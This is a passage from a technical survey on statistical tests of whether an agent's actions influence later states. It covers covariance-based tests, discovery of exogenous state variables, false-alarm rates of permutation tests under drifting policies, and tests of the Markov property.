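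In simulations from 2018 and 2019, Shah and Peters ran the test on data sets of 50 to 400 observations, using boosted decision trees for the predictions. The false-alarm rate was acceptable once there were enough data to learn the averages. They also showed how to make the test fail at any sample size. They made both variables follow the same wave-like function of the state, plus independent noise, with waves narrow enough for the trees to miss. The test then rejected a true null hypothesis too often, whether there were 100, 1,000 or 10,000 observations.

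When the state and action have several components, the analyst can compute T for every pair and use the largest absolute value. With 25 state variables and four action variables there are 100 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.48. Shah and Peters instead simulate normal variables with the same correlations as the products, which gives a lower threshold when many pairs are closely related.

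### Applying the test to one long log

Shah and Peters's theory assumes independent observations, but dependence between steps is less of a problem than it seems. In an autonomous environment with a fully recorded state, the error in the best possible prediction of the next state averages zero, whatever happened earlier and whatever the agent has just done. The products εξ are therefore uncorrelated across steps, even if the agent learns from its history. Fitting good predictions to dependent data is harder, especially if the environment changes over time.

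Wieck-Sosa, Haddad and Ramdas (2025), in *The Dynamic Generalized Covariance Measure for Conditional Independence Testing*, extended the test to a single series whose behaviour may drift or change abruptly. Their predictions can vary over time, and the errors may depend on one another. They use the largest running total of the products in the log instead of the overall total. To set the threshold, they estimate how variable the products are in a moving window, simulate many random series with the same variability, and compute the largest running total for each.

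A running total can reveal an effect that reverses. Suppose the products have a standard deviation of 1 and average +0.2 for the first 500 steps and −0.2 for the next 500. The final total is about zero, so the original test would usually miss the effect. But halfway through, the total is about 100. Dividing this by √1,000 gives about 3.2, which exceeds the running-total test's threshold of about 2.24. Because this threshold is higher than the original test's, the running-total test has somewhat less power to detect a steady effect.

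The method also allows time lags, so an analyst can test whether an action is related to the state several steps later. Lagged tests could reveal delayed effects, like the one through unrecorded irritation described in the first section.

### Effects that the correlation misses

Like the original test, the version for changing series can miss effects that cancel across states. He and colleagues study a case where the correlation between the two errors varies with the state as a sine wave and averages exactly zero.

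Their remedy is to compare pairs of steps. For each pair, the analyst multiplies the two steps' products of errors together and gives the result more weight if the two states are similar. Within a region where the effect is positive or one where it is negative, both products tend to have the same sign as the effect, so multiplying them tends to give a positive number and the regions no longer cancel each other out.

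The analyst has to decide how close two states must be to count as similar. If the range is too wide, regions with opposite effects mix again, and if it is too narrow, too few pairs remain. He and colleagues choose the range that gives the clearest signal on separate training data. This increases power but can increase false alarms, because flawed predictions create local patterns that look like effects. With 200 training observations, the false-alarm rate rose sharply for some ranges, and the method tended to select those ranges. With 1,000, the rate stayed under control for every range. *Testing Conditional Independence via the Spectral Generalized Covariance Measure* (2025) develops another flexible test. Its false-alarm rates were close to the intended level in its main simulations, but it too assumes independent observations.

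Some effects have no correlation with the action in any state. *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* (Lundborg, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example Y = X² + noise, where X is equally likely to be positive or negative. Similarly, if a car slows down whenever the driver turns the wheel, and left and right turns are equally likely, the steering angle affects the next speed but is uncorrelated with it. Giving more weight to certain states doesn't help, because the correlation is zero in all of them. The analyst could test the square of the angle instead, but has to choose this before seeing the test data.

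### Predicting with and without the action

A more general approach is to train one model with the action as an input and one without it, then compare their errors on held-out data. Burkart and Király (2017) base a test on this comparison in *Predictive Independence Testing, Predictive Conditional Independence Testing, and Predictive Graphical Modelling*. They show that, with a suitable measure of error, two variables are conditionally independent exactly when adding one doesn't improve the best prediction of the other. For an agent's log, the analyst would train both models on the earlier part, then test whether the model with the action has significantly smaller errors on the later part.

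The measure of error determines which effects the comparison can detect. With the logarithmic penalty, the expected improvement for perfect models is I(S';A|S), so the comparison can detect any effect. With squared error, it can detect only effects on the average next state. If a heater setting makes a room's temperature more erratic without changing its average, the best models with and without the action have the same squared error. If the next state has only two possible values, any effect changes its average, so the comparison can detect it with squared error too.

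The usual p-value for this comparison can also be wrong when the actions have no effect. Two good models then make nearly the same predictions, so the difference between their errors is close to zero at every step, and so is its standard error. The ratio of the mean difference to its standard error need not follow a normal distribution, which the usual p-value requires.

Lundborg and colleagues discuss the existing fix of measuring the two models' errors on separate halves of the held-out data. This usually restores the normal distribution but greatly reduces power. Suppose the noise has variance 1, both models are perfect, and there are 10,000 held-out steps. The difference between the two mean squared errors has a standard error of about 0.028, so including the action has to reduce the error by about 0.07 for a one-sided test at the 5% level to have 80% power. For a linear effect, a reduction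 of about 0.0008 is enough with the generalised covariance measure.

Lundborg and colleagues' projected covariance measure combines the two approaches. On one half of the data, the analyst fits models with and without the action and takes the difference between their predictions, which estimates how the action changes the expected outcome in each state. On the other half, the analyst tests whether this difference correlates with the errors of a model that ignores the action. In the steering example, the analyst would use the first half to find that speed depends on the square of the angle and the second half to confirm it. In simple linear problems, the smallest detectable improvement shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n, as it does for the best possible test. Because the result depends on how the data are split, they recommend a version that combines several splits.

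*The Holdout Randomization Test for Feature Selection in Black Box Models* (2018) describes a test that doesn't require training a second model. The analyst trains one model with the action as an input and records its error on held-out data. They then repeatedly replace the held-out actions with random draws from their distribution given the state, and recompute the error each time. If the error is unusually small with the real actions, those actions carry information about the outcome. This saves a lot of computing when a model takes days to train, but the analyst has to know or estimate the distribution of the actions well.

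The generalised covariance measure is a good first test of a log if the effect probably has the same direction in most states, because it needs only two predictions and no data splitting. The projected covariance measure is safer if the direction may vary or the effect may be curved. Neither detects an action that changes only the spread of the next state, unless the analyst also tests a quantity such as the squared prediction error.

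### A screening test for model errors

In *To Learn or Not to Learn*, Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) use similar tools for a different purpose. Their test, from control engineering, is meant to identify control problems for which reinforcement learning isn't worth the computing time. They assume that the engineer already has a model of the system and a conventional controller that plans with it.

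The first part of their test simulates how much the controller would gain from knowing every disturbance in advance. If the gain is small, they recommend keeping the conventional controller. Otherwise, the second part compares the model's errors with the recorded state and input (the engineers' word for the action) to check whether the errors are predictable.

This comparison uses the randomised dependence coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1. To compute it, an analyst replaces each variable with its ranks, applies random sine functions to the ranks, and finds the combinations of the results that have the highest correlation. The random functions let the coefficient detect curved relationships that ordinary correlation misses. Computing time grows only slightly faster than the amount of data.

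The coefficient can be well above zero by chance, so Schulte and colleagues compare it with values from mismatched data that pair the errors from one run with the states and inputs from another. They then rescale it so that anything below the 5% threshold becomes 0, and call the result learnability. For example, if the threshold is 0.25, a raw coefficient of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

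Only two of the five problems used to test the full procedure reached its second part. Both involved balancing a pole on a moving cart. When the disturbances were random noise, learnability was 0.00, and none of the five agents trained with the better of two learning algorithms beat the conventional controller. When the model left out friction and bumps in the track, learnability was 0.98, and all five agents beat the controller. The procedure screened out four problems, including the one with random noise, and took between about a seventh and a twenty-first of the time needed to tune and train agents on them. Two cases are too few to estimate how often the second part gives a wrong answer.

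The test checks whether the model's errors depend on the state and input taken together. The state alone can produce a positive result, so the test doesn't show whether actions affect the environment. Suppose the next state is 0.9 times the current state plus noise, whatever the agent does, but the model uses 0.5. The errors then depend on the state, and learnability can be high even though the environment is autonomous. Friction and bumps depend mainly on the cart's speed and position, so the result of 0.98 may have had little to do with the input.

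Learnability can also be near zero when the action clearly affects the environment. For example, the next state might be 0.9 times the current state plus 0.5 times the action plus noise. If the model is exactly right, its errors contain only the noise, so learnability is zero apart from false alarms. To test for influence, the analyst would have to use a model that predicts the next state without the action, and check whether its errors depend on the action given the current state.

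## Finding which parts of the state respond to actions

A test of the whole state can show that actions affect something, but the analyst may already know that and need to find out which parts they affect. *On-line reinforcement learning for optimization of real-life energy trading strategy* (Lepak and Wawrzyński, 2023) considers electricity traders on the Polish day-ahead market, such as a group of households with solar panels and a battery. The group's bids change how much energy is in the battery, so the environment is controlled. But the state also includes market prices, weather forecasts and the day of the week, which the bids hardly affect, if at all.

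Write x for the exogenous part of the state and e for the rest, the responsive part. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, by Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, defines the split by requiring that

P(x',e'|x,e,a) = P(x'|x) · P(e'|x,e,a).

The exogenous part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions and of the responsive part. It can still affect the responsive part, as when sunshine charges a battery. If the whole state is exogenous, the environment is autonomous.

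### Influence through a chain

The obvious approach is to test each variable against the action separately, but this misses indirect effects. Suppose a wholesaler flips a coin at each step to decide whether to order an extra unit of stock (a = 1) or not (a = 0). Inventory I and price P then change as follows, leaving out constants:

I' = 0.5 I + a + noise

P' = 0.8 P − 0.15 I + noise

Both noise terms have variance 1. The new stock arrives too late to affect the next price, so a one-step test of the price against the action correctly finds no effect. But the order raises the next inventory by 1, which lowers the price one step later by 0.15. The wholesaler's actions therefore affect the price, but only indirectly, through inventory.

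A test of the whole state would still reject autonomy, because orders affect the next inventory. Concluding from the one-step test that the price is exogenous would be a mistake.

One remedy is to test whether the action affects the price two steps later. This takes about 2,300 steps for 80% power, because the effect is small and the noise from both steps adds up. Testing the links separately takes about 30 steps for the effect of orders on inventory and 210 for the effect of inventory on the price.

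*Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (2023, last revised January 2026), an extended version of the 2018 paper, defines exogenous variables by their behaviour at all later steps. Its criterion uses a diagram in which arrows run from the action and from each variable to whatever they directly affect. A variable is exogenous if no path of arrows leads from the action to it.

A path shows only that influence is possible. If orders move the inventory between 50 and 60 units, but the price reacts only when inventory falls below 10, orders don't influence the price even though a path connects them.

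The equation for the split leads to a test that doesn't need a diagram. Given x, the next x must be independent of both the action and e. The wholesaler's price fails this test because inventory helps predict the next price.

The analyst has to apply the test to the right set of variables. No trader affects rain or air pressure, but rain fails the test on its own because today's pressure helps to predict tomorrow's rain. The two pass when tested together. With 25 variables there are more than 33 million possible sets, so the analyst needs an efficient way to search them.

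### Searching for the exogenous part

Sometimes a combination of recorded variables is exogenous even though none of them is exogenous on its own. In one of the simulations by Dietterich and colleagues, X is exogenous and E responds to actions, but the log contains only the mixtures 0.4X + 0.6E and 0.7X + 0.3E. Both mixtures respond to actions because they contain E, but subtracting twice the second from the first cancels E and leaves −X, which is exogenous.

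Their algorithms therefore search over linear combinations for the exogenous part with the largest variance, while keeping the conditional mutual information between the next x and the pair (e, a), given x, below a small tolerance. Because this mutual information is hard to compute, they replace it with a measure based on partial correlations. For single variables, the measure is the squared covariance that remains after accounting for x, divided by the product of the two variances. For several variables, it adds up similar terms. It detects only linear relationships, so it would miss an effect like that of the steering angle on speed in the previous section.

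The global algorithm starts by treating all d dimensions of the state as exogenous. If the measure is above 0.05, it searches for the best set of d − 1 combinations, then d − 2, and stops at the first set whose measure is 0.05 or lower. This can require d difficult optimisations.

The stepwise algorithm is faster because it looks for one combination at a time. It first picks the combination whose next value has the weakest link to the action. It then checks the full condition, including e, before accepting that combination, because it could have picked a variable like the wholesaler's price. But it can miss exogenous variables that affect each other. If temperature affects the next hour's humidity and humidity affects the next hour's temperature, each can fail the check on its own, and the algorithm doesn't test them as a pair.

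The researchers then fitted a linear prediction of the reward from x, subtracted it from the reward, and trained an agent on the remainder. This removes noise that the agent can't control. They tested this method on a simulator built from five days of hourly data from a mobile network with 105 cells. The agent chose the signal strength at which phones could switch to another frequency band, and its reward was higher when fewer users had low bandwidth. The number of active users also affected the reward, but the agent didn't control it. An agent trained on the remaining reward finished improving after 165 steps. By then, an agent trained on the full reward had made 73% of the same improvement, and needed another 90 steps for the rest.

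Removing the exogenous reward doesn't always help. The variance of the total reward is the sum of the variances of its two parts plus twice their covariance. If the parts tend to move in opposite directions, they partly cancel, and removing one can leave a reward that varies more than the total did. In the simulation with X and E, the exogenous part had a variance of 0.235, but twice the covariance was −0.388, so removing it raised the variance. As expected, an agent given the true split learned more slowly than one trained on the full reward. Agents using the estimated splits did not learn more slowly, which Dietterich and colleagues attribute to additional exogenous state they hadn't known about.

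That explanation is doubtful because the action enters the equation for E directly. Any combination that includes E must respond to the action at least slightly, so X is the only part that is exactly exogenous. The tolerance of 0.05 may have let a weakly responsive combination through. Including it could still speed up learning, but that isn't evidence that actions have no effect on it.

In a third simulation, with 15 exogenous and 15 responsive variables, both algorithms led to much faster learning than the full reward. The extended version also reports large exogenous parts and faster learning in a range of artificial problems. It keeps the cut-off of 0.05.

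### Errors when testing many variables

The cut-off of 0.05 is a fixed threshold on the measure, not a significance level. The wholesaler's price scores only about 0.01, so the global algorithm would accept an exogenous part in an environment that has none, however long the log is. A test for a link between inventory and price would probably detect one within a few hundred steps.

Chance correlations can cause the opposite error. Suppose 15 candidate variables, 15 other variables and one action are all unrelated noise. The measure adds up 15 × 16 = 240 squared correlations, each averaging about 1/n in a log of n steps. With 1,000 steps the total is about 0.24, so the candidates would fail even though they are exogenous. The average total falls to 0.05 only at about 4,800 steps.

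Significance tests account for the length of the log, but testing more variables produces more false alarms, just as testing more states does. With 25 variables, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each p-value to 0.002.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the variables it flags. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th smallest with k × 0.05/25, and flags every variable up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.005, 0.007 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The procedure flags four variables, but the Bonferroni correction flags only one. The guarantee on the false discovery rate requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a certain way.

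Drawing the whole diagram requires many more tests: 25 for arrows from the action and 25 × 24 = 600 for arrows between variables. Suppose five of the 25 variables are responsive. Each exogenous variable has six chances of a false arrow, one from the action and five from the responsive variables. At the 5% level, about 26% of exogenous variables would get at least one. False arrows between exogenous variables can spread the error further. A Bonferroni correction for all 625 tests would prevent most of this, but each test would need about three times as much data for the same power.

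Stricter thresholds also make real effects easier to miss. Because exogeneity is the null hypothesis, a variable is classified as exogenous by default when the log contains little information about it. If the analyst then leaves that variable out of planning, the agent will ignore any effect its actions have on it. It is safer to call a variable exogenous only if the confidence intervals rule out any effect large enough to matter, including effects through other variables.

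The set that looks most independent of the action in a search may score well partly by chance. The analyst can avoid this problem by searching in one part of the log and testing the chosen set in another.

### When designers assume the split

Designers often think the split is obvious and skip the search. Liu, Wright and White (2021) study what designers can gain from this in *Exploiting Action Impact Regularity and Exogenous State Variables for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. An environment has Action Impact Regularity of size ε if, for every x and every pair of actions, P(x'|x,a) and P(x'|x,a') differ by at most ε in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If selling shares makes the price drop with probability 0.05 and otherwise has no effect, then ε is at most 0.05. When ε = 0, x is exogenous.

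The definition allows small direct effects on x but none through e. It therefore doesn't cover the wholesaler's price, which depends on inventory.

As a result, the log no longer needs good coverage. Suppose a log comes from an agent that never sold any shares. It has no record of what selling earned, but it does contain the prices. If sales don't move prices, the analyst can replay the prices and calculate what any sequence of sales would have earned. For every recorded change in x, the paper's algorithm, FQI-AIR, tries every action with every possible value of e and uses a model to calculate the reward and the next e. It works backwards from the last step to estimate the best total reward.

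The policy it finds falls short of the best one by at most

2vH(ε + ε_p) + an estimation error,

where v is the largest possible total reward, H is the number of steps per episode and ε_p is the error in the model of e. The estimation error shrinks as the number of logged episodes grows, down to a level set by how well the fitted functions can represent the true values. With 100 steps per episode, the first term reaches v when ε is only 0.005, and from then on the bound is useless.

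The algorithm did much better in simulations than the bound guarantees. The agent had to sell ten shares within 100 steps in one simulation and manage an inventory in the other. Liu and colleagues used logs from a random policy, a nearly optimal policy and a fixed rule, which in the share problem was never to sell. With ε = 0, FQI-AIR outperformed four other methods on all of these logs, even though the researchers tuned those methods using their true performance. With ε = 0.8, every method did worse, but FQI-AIR was still the best except in the inventory problem with the log from the nearly optimal policy. The bound assumes the worst effect at every step, whereas in the share problem the price could react only when the agent sold.

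They also tested it on real data. One task was to sell a bitcoin within ten hours at historical prices, and the other was to switch a simulated hybrid car between fuel and battery on recorded driving patterns. FQI-AIR again did best. But a simulated sale can't change historical prices, so the bitcoin experiment has ε = 0 by construction. It shows that the algorithm works if the assumption is true, but doesn't test whether the assumption is true of the bitcoin market.

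Liu and colleagues take the split as given and don't estimate ε. Their method is most useful for logs that couldn't provide an estimate anyway. If the agent never sold, for example, no one can learn from the log how selling affects prices.

Even a log with good coverage would have to be very long. Suppose the price rises about half the time, both when the agent sells and when it waits. To estimate the difference to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence, an analyst needs about 77,000 occasions of each action, and that is for only one event in one state.

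Support for the assumption must therefore come mostly from outside the log. Lepak and Wawrzyński had no records of earlier trading, so they assume that the trader is large enough to place the market's minimum bid of 0.1 megawatt-hours but too small to move prices. Given this assumption, replaying the recorded prices and weather gives an unbiased estimate of a fixed strategy's profit. They note that a larger trader would need an elaborate model of its own effect on prices. As another safeguard, Liu and colleagues suggest forbidding sales above a size known to have little effect.

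### Between a bandit and full planning

An analyst can also use an estimate of ε without putting each variable in one of two groups. The difference in value between two actions is

r(s,a) − r(s,a') + Σₛ' [P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a')] V(s'),

where r is the immediate reward and V(s') is the value of continuing from s'. Suppose the estimates of V are off by at most 10 units. If the two distributions of next states have a total variation distance of 0.05, these errors change the comparison by at most 2 × 0.05 × 10 = 1 unit. If the distance is 1, they can change it by 20. If it is zero, they cancel, and the problem is a contextual bandit.

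Selective Uncertainty Propagation, a method presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, builds confidence intervals by estimating how much the actions shift the next states and carrying over uncertainty about the future only to that extent. Its intervals can therefore be almost as narrow as a bandit's when actions have little influence, and they widen when actions have more. The reported benefits come from toy environments. In practice, the size of the shift is itself uncertain, especially for actions the agent rarely took.

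### Controllable states hidden in images

If the log consists of camera images, the variables are unknown. In an exogenous block MDP, each image depends on a small controllable state, such as a robot's position, and on exogenous noise, such as people walking past. Both are recoverable from the image. The noise may be complicated and persist from one image to the next, but actions don't affect it. The task is to learn an encoder, a function that extracts the controllable state from the image and ignores the noise.

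If the log contains the actions, a common approach is to train a network to guess each action from the images before and after it. In images of a robot among passers-by, for example, only the robot's movement helps the network guess. If the log doesn't contain the actions, finding which parts of the state respond to them is impossible in general, as Misra and colleagues proved in 2024. For example, a video of several moving robots doesn't show which one the agent was controlling.

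*Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) finds the controllable state by comparing videos from two agents that behave differently. The controllable state changes differently in the two sets of videos, but the noise follows the same probabilities in both. Suppose a robot turns left or right while people move in the background, and agent A goes left 80% of the time and agent B 30%. With equal numbers of videos, an image of the robot on the left comes from A with probability 0.8/1.1 = 73%, and one of it on the right with probability 0.2/0.9 = 22%. The people in the background don't help to tell the agents apart. The best classifier for guessing which agent made the video therefore separates left from right, which is the controllable state.

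With little data, a flexible classifier may memorise which images came from which agent. The full algorithm, CRAFT, works with longer episodes and groups pairs of successive images by how likely each agent is to have produced them. Levine and colleagues prove that the amount of data it needs doesn't depend directly on how complicated the noise is. Both agents have to reach every controllable transition often enough, their choices have to differ enough in every controllable state, and the controllable state has to change without randomness. Levine and colleagues have tested CRAFT only on a toy problem.

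The proof also assumes that the agents ignore the noise when they choose their actions. Suppose agent A carries an umbrella on 90% of dark days and 10% of bright days, while agent B decides by coin flip. If half of all days are dark, both carry umbrellas half the time, so the umbrella alone doesn't show which agent is in the video. The best classifier checks whether the umbrella matches the sky, so the encoder learns a mixture of the controllable umbrella and the uncontrollable weather.

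Earlier work on these models makes the same assumption, which Misra and colleagues justify by arguing that expert agents wouldn't base decisions on noise. But "noise" here means everything that actions don't affect, including traffic, weather and market prices. Good drivers react to traffic and good traders watch prices, so logs from skilled agents often violate the assumption.

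## Checking the assumptions and the false-alarm rate

The tests in the previous sections keep their false-alarm rate near 5% only if the log meets their assumptions. Most of the tests require a complete state and transition probabilities that stay constant over time. An analyst can test both requirements, and can also run the whole procedure on data that contain no influence and count how often it detects influence.

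### Agents that never met

Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, checked the false-alarm rate of an ordinary permutation test. They trained simple learning agents in two games: a social dilemma, in which players choose each round whether to cooperate, and a race whose payoff depends on how many players arrive together. They then paired agents from separate runs and tested whether one agent's moves (the action) influenced the other's next moves (the state). The paired agents never played together, so the true influence is zero.

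Each run lasted 12,000 rounds. The experiment used 100 random seeds and 20 pairs from each, for a total of 2,000 pairs per game. The researchers measured influence by transfer entropy and compared it with the values from 200 random shuffles of the first agent's moves. With 200 shuffles and a 5% threshold, a test should reject a true null of no influence 10/201 = 4.98% of the time. This test rejected the null for 100% of pairs in the social dilemma and 99.95% in the race.

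The cause is that the frequency of each move drifted in both runs. This happened because the agents started out choosing at random and explored less and less, until only 2% of their moves were random by round 7,823.

A simplified example shows how this causes a false alarm. Suppose agents A and B, in separate runs, each play move 1 with probability 0.5 in the first half of the log and 0.1 in the second half. If A plays 1, the log is probably still in its first half, so B is more likely to play 1 next. When B's current move is 0, B plays 1 next 39% of the time if A's current move is 1, and 19% of the time if A's current move is 0. Shuffling A's moves across the whole log makes both figures 24%. The real log therefore looks very different from every shuffled copy, even though A has no effect on B.

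Time plays the same role here as the forecast in the umbrella example. Comparing steps with the same current state doesn't solve the problem, because B's current move is only a weak clue to how far into the log a step occurs.

Drift can raise the false-alarm rate only if both the policy and the environment change over time. A changing policy does not raise it if the transition probabilities are constant and the state is complete. Nor does a changing environment, if the policy is constant and depends only on the current state.

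The test can report influence even when the two drifts don't match. Papadopoulos and Psannis gave the agents different starting levels of exploration, then different rates of decline, and the test still reported influence in every pair. It did the same for artificial sequences, with no agents or games, in which one frequency rose and the other fell. For sequences with the same overall frequencies but no drift, the test reported influence 5.8% of the time.

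Keeping exploration constant from the start reduced the false-alarm rate in the social dilemma only to 23.5%, because the agents' behaviour still changed as they learned. For agents that used neural networks, the rate was 44%.

### Dropping, shifting and shuffling in blocks

The researchers compared several remedies. Each run of the original social dilemma had one learner and an opponent that never cooperated, while the race had four learners, so they also tested three of the remedies on a social dilemma with four learners.

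| Method | Social dilemma, one learner | Social dilemma, four learners | Race, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle across the whole log | 100% | – | 99.95% |
| Circular shift | 100% | – | 98.2% |
| Drop the first 8,000 rounds | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.8% |
| Shuffle within 32 blocks of time | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Add the block to the state and shuffle within blocks | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

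Dropping the first 8,000 rounds removes the period in which exploration declines, and this works in the social dilemma with one learner. The false-alarm rate of 3.05% is below 4.98% because the agents rarely deviated from their usual move in the remaining rounds, and a permutation test on so few deviations rejects less often than it should. Artificial sequences with the same frequencies and no drift gave a rate of 2.65%.

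Dropping the early rounds of the race still leaves a false-alarm rate more than twice the intended one, and moving the cutoff later doesn't help. The rate was 8.1% in rounds 4,000 to 8,000 and 11.8% in the last 4,000. Papadopoulos and Psannis suspect that the agents were still adapting to each other, but they didn't test this.

A circular shift moves one agent's whole sequence along by a random number of rounds and wraps the end around to the beginning. This keeps the order of the moves, but the shifted copies lose the matching drift between the two agents, just as the shuffled copies do. For example, a shift of 3,000 rounds pairs one agent's exploratory opening with a period in which the other has mostly settled.

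Shuffling within blocks keeps the drift in the copies. In the simplified example, an analyst would shuffle A's moves separately in each half of the log. The copies would then show the same 39% and 19% as the real log, so the real log would no longer stand out. Papadopoulos and Psannis used 32 blocks of 375 rounds. The exact number mattered little once the blocks were short enough. The false-alarm rate was 78% with four blocks, 16.5% with eight, and between 2% and 5.5% at every setting they tried from 16 to 256.

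Shuffling within blocks fails if the drift is fast enough to matter within a block. Its false-alarm rate rose to 31.75% on artificial sequences whose frequencies swung up and down quickly.

None of the three remedies reached the intended false-alarm rate in the social dilemma with four learners. Dropping the early rounds did slightly better than shuffling within blocks, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. An analyst therefore can't assume a remedy that worked for one set of agents will work for another, even in the same game.

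Taking differences between successive moves, a common way to remove a trend, gave a false-alarm rate of 5.0% on 200 pairs from the one-learner social dilemma. But the test is then for a different hypothesis, that changes in one agent's moves predict changes in the other's.

### What the remedies can still detect

A test that never reports influence has no false alarms, so the researchers also measured power. They took the same unconnected pairs and made the second agent copy the first agent's previous move with probability c. For the social dilemma with one learner, the table gives the share of 200 pairs in which each method reported influence.

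| c | Shuffle whole log | Drop early rounds | Add block to state | Shuffle within blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.5% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 15.5% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 26.5% | 21.0% | 39.5% |
| 0.04 | 100% | 48.5% | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| 0.08 | 100% | 82.0% | 98.0% | 100% |

The ordinary test reports influence whether or not there is any, so its perfect detection rate is uninformative. Among the other tests, shuffling within blocks detects influence most often at every strength up to 0.08. Dropping the early rounds loses power partly because it discards two thirds of the log, and partly because the remaining moves hardly vary, which leaves little for the second agent to copy.

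That ranking reverses when the influence is slow. In another experiment, Papadopoulos and Psannis put two learners in a game with three agents that ignored their observations and cooperated less over time. The learners could see how many players had cooperated, so the three agents could influence them. Dropping the early rounds detected this influence in 57.5% of pairs, and shuffling within blocks detected it in 43.2%. The shuffled copies keep any trend that lasts longer than a block, including the part that carries a real effect.

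If prompts gradually tire users over months, an analyst who shuffles only within each week could miss most of the effect. No shuffling scheme can distinguish a slow effect of the agent from a slow change that coincided with its actions.

### Re-pairing whole runs

Shuffling single steps can also cause false alarms when nothing drifts. Suppose the action and the state are unrelated, and each keeps 90% of its previous value at each step and adds fresh noise. Both series then spend long stretches above or below their averages, and some of these stretches overlap by chance. In a log of 1,000 steps, their correlation varies as much as it would in about 105 independent observations. Shuffling single steps breaks up the stretches, so the correlations in the shuffled copies vary only as much as they would in 1,000 independent observations. A test of the raw correlation that should reject 5% of the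 time would therefore reject about 53% of the time.

A test that fully accounts for the current state avoids this problem, but an imperfect model's errors often persist from step to step.

The screening test by Schulte and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping each run intact when it creates mismatched data. It pairs the errors from one run with the states and inputs from another, matched by time step. Each sequence keeps its own persistence, and any change over time that all runs share stays aligned. The mismatch removes only the link between the errors and states of the same run.

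A test at the 5% level needs at least four runs. Three runs can be paired in only six ways, so the p-value can't fall below 1/6. Four runs allow 24 pairings, which lowers the minimum to 1/24.

The false-alarm rate is exact if the runs are independent and follow the same distribution, and if the two sequences within a run are unrelated under the null. Feedback violates the last condition. If a gust of wind pushes a drone off course, the model's error at that step affects the drone's later positions, and the controller responds to them. The errors and states of one run are then linked over time, even if each error is independent of the state in which it occurs. Re-paired runs don't have this link, so Schulte and colleagues call their test approximate for systems with feedback.

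Feedback is a greater problem in a test of influence, because most agents respond to the state. In the earlier room with the thermostat and the broken heater, warmth follows "on" 70% of the time and "off" 60%. If the analyst pairs this room's temperatures with another room's switching, the gap disappears, so the heater appears to have an effect although it does nothing. Re-pairing whole runs is safe for raw actions only if the agent ignored the state. Otherwise, the analyst should first predict the actions and outcomes from the state and subtract those predictions, as in the generalised covariance measure, and treat the p-value as approximate.

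### Company actions and company accounts

The choice of null model also matters in real data. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) uses a log of 2,901 American public companies over 31 quarters, from 2018 to 2025. The log records 71 types of corporate action, such as taking on debt or replacing a director, and 11 items from the companies' accounts.

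Because there is no simulator to provide the right answers, three annotators judged whether each action directly changes each item through some accounting mechanism. They did not see the data, and a financial expert settled most of their disagreements. The final labels were 222 pairs of action and item as direct, 429 as not direct and 130 as uncertain. All three annotators agreed on only 95 of the direct pairs. In a pair labelled "not direct", the action may still affect the item through another item.

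The researchers compared companies that took an action with companies that didn't, over the quarter of the filing and the next three quarters. They checked whether direct pairs showed stronger evidence of an effect than other pairs with the same action. The AUC was 0.658, where guessing would give 0.5.

The data were scrambled in eight ways, 400 times each, to find out how much of this result came from something other than the actions' effects. The average AUC after scrambling ranged from 0.501 to 0.556.

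| Scrambling method | Average AUC | Share of the excess over 0.5 that remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels within each action | 0.501 | 99% |
| Swap whole histories of actions between companies | 0.501 | 99% |
| Shift each company's actions by at least five quarters | 0.538 | 76% |
| Circular shift with the highest average | 0.556 | 65% |

Shifting a company's actions in time changes when it acted but not which company acted. Companies that issue shares, for instance, may have different accounts from other companies even in periods when they issue none. About a quarter of the apparent signal comes from such differences. Shuffling labels or swapping histories between companies removes these differences from the baseline, so an analyst who used only those methods would attribute too much of the signal to the actions.

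A shift can also be too short. The test covers four quarters, so an action shifted by one quarter still has most of its real effect inside that window. After one-quarter shifts, the AUC was between 0.627 and 0.675, about the same as in the real data. It fell to around 0.5 only for shifts of five to eight quarters. Including short shifts would count part of the real effect as chance, so Jonnalagedda and colleagues chose a minimum of five quarters for their main comparison.

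None of the scrambled data sets reached 0.658, so the log contains information about which effects are direct, though only a modest amount. A score that doesn't use the accounts, and only counts how many other actions have a direct label for the same item, has an AUC of 0.860. A high AUC on these data is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the AUC from the labels alone.

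The individual tests also flagged many pairs for the 25 actions where the annotators had labelled no item as direct. For the typical action in this group, the tests flagged 27% of pairs, compared with 8% after the five-quarter shifts. Indirect effects or common causes could explain the difference, but the labels don't distinguish between the two.

Rare actions led to both false alarms and missed effects. In simulations with well-behaved data and no effect, the test falsely detected one 15.6% of the time when ten companies took an action, and 6.2% of the time when 80 did. Jonnalagedda and colleagues then added artificial effects to the real data. Detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation with 80% power required about 750 occurrences of an action, and 40 of the 71 actions had fewer. Real actions cluster in fewer companies than the artificial ones did, so they probably need more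 than 750.

### Testing whether the state is complete

A complete state has the Markov property: earlier steps add no information about the next state. Shi's survey describes two tests of this property, the one from the earlier tiger example, published in 2020, and one by Zhou and colleagues from 2023. Both look at pairs of steps that are some distance apart, say three steps:

1. Predict some feature of the later observation from the observation and action just before it, and record the error.
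2. Predict some feature of the earlier observation and action from the observation and action just after them, and record the error.
3. Multiply the two errors and average the products over the log.

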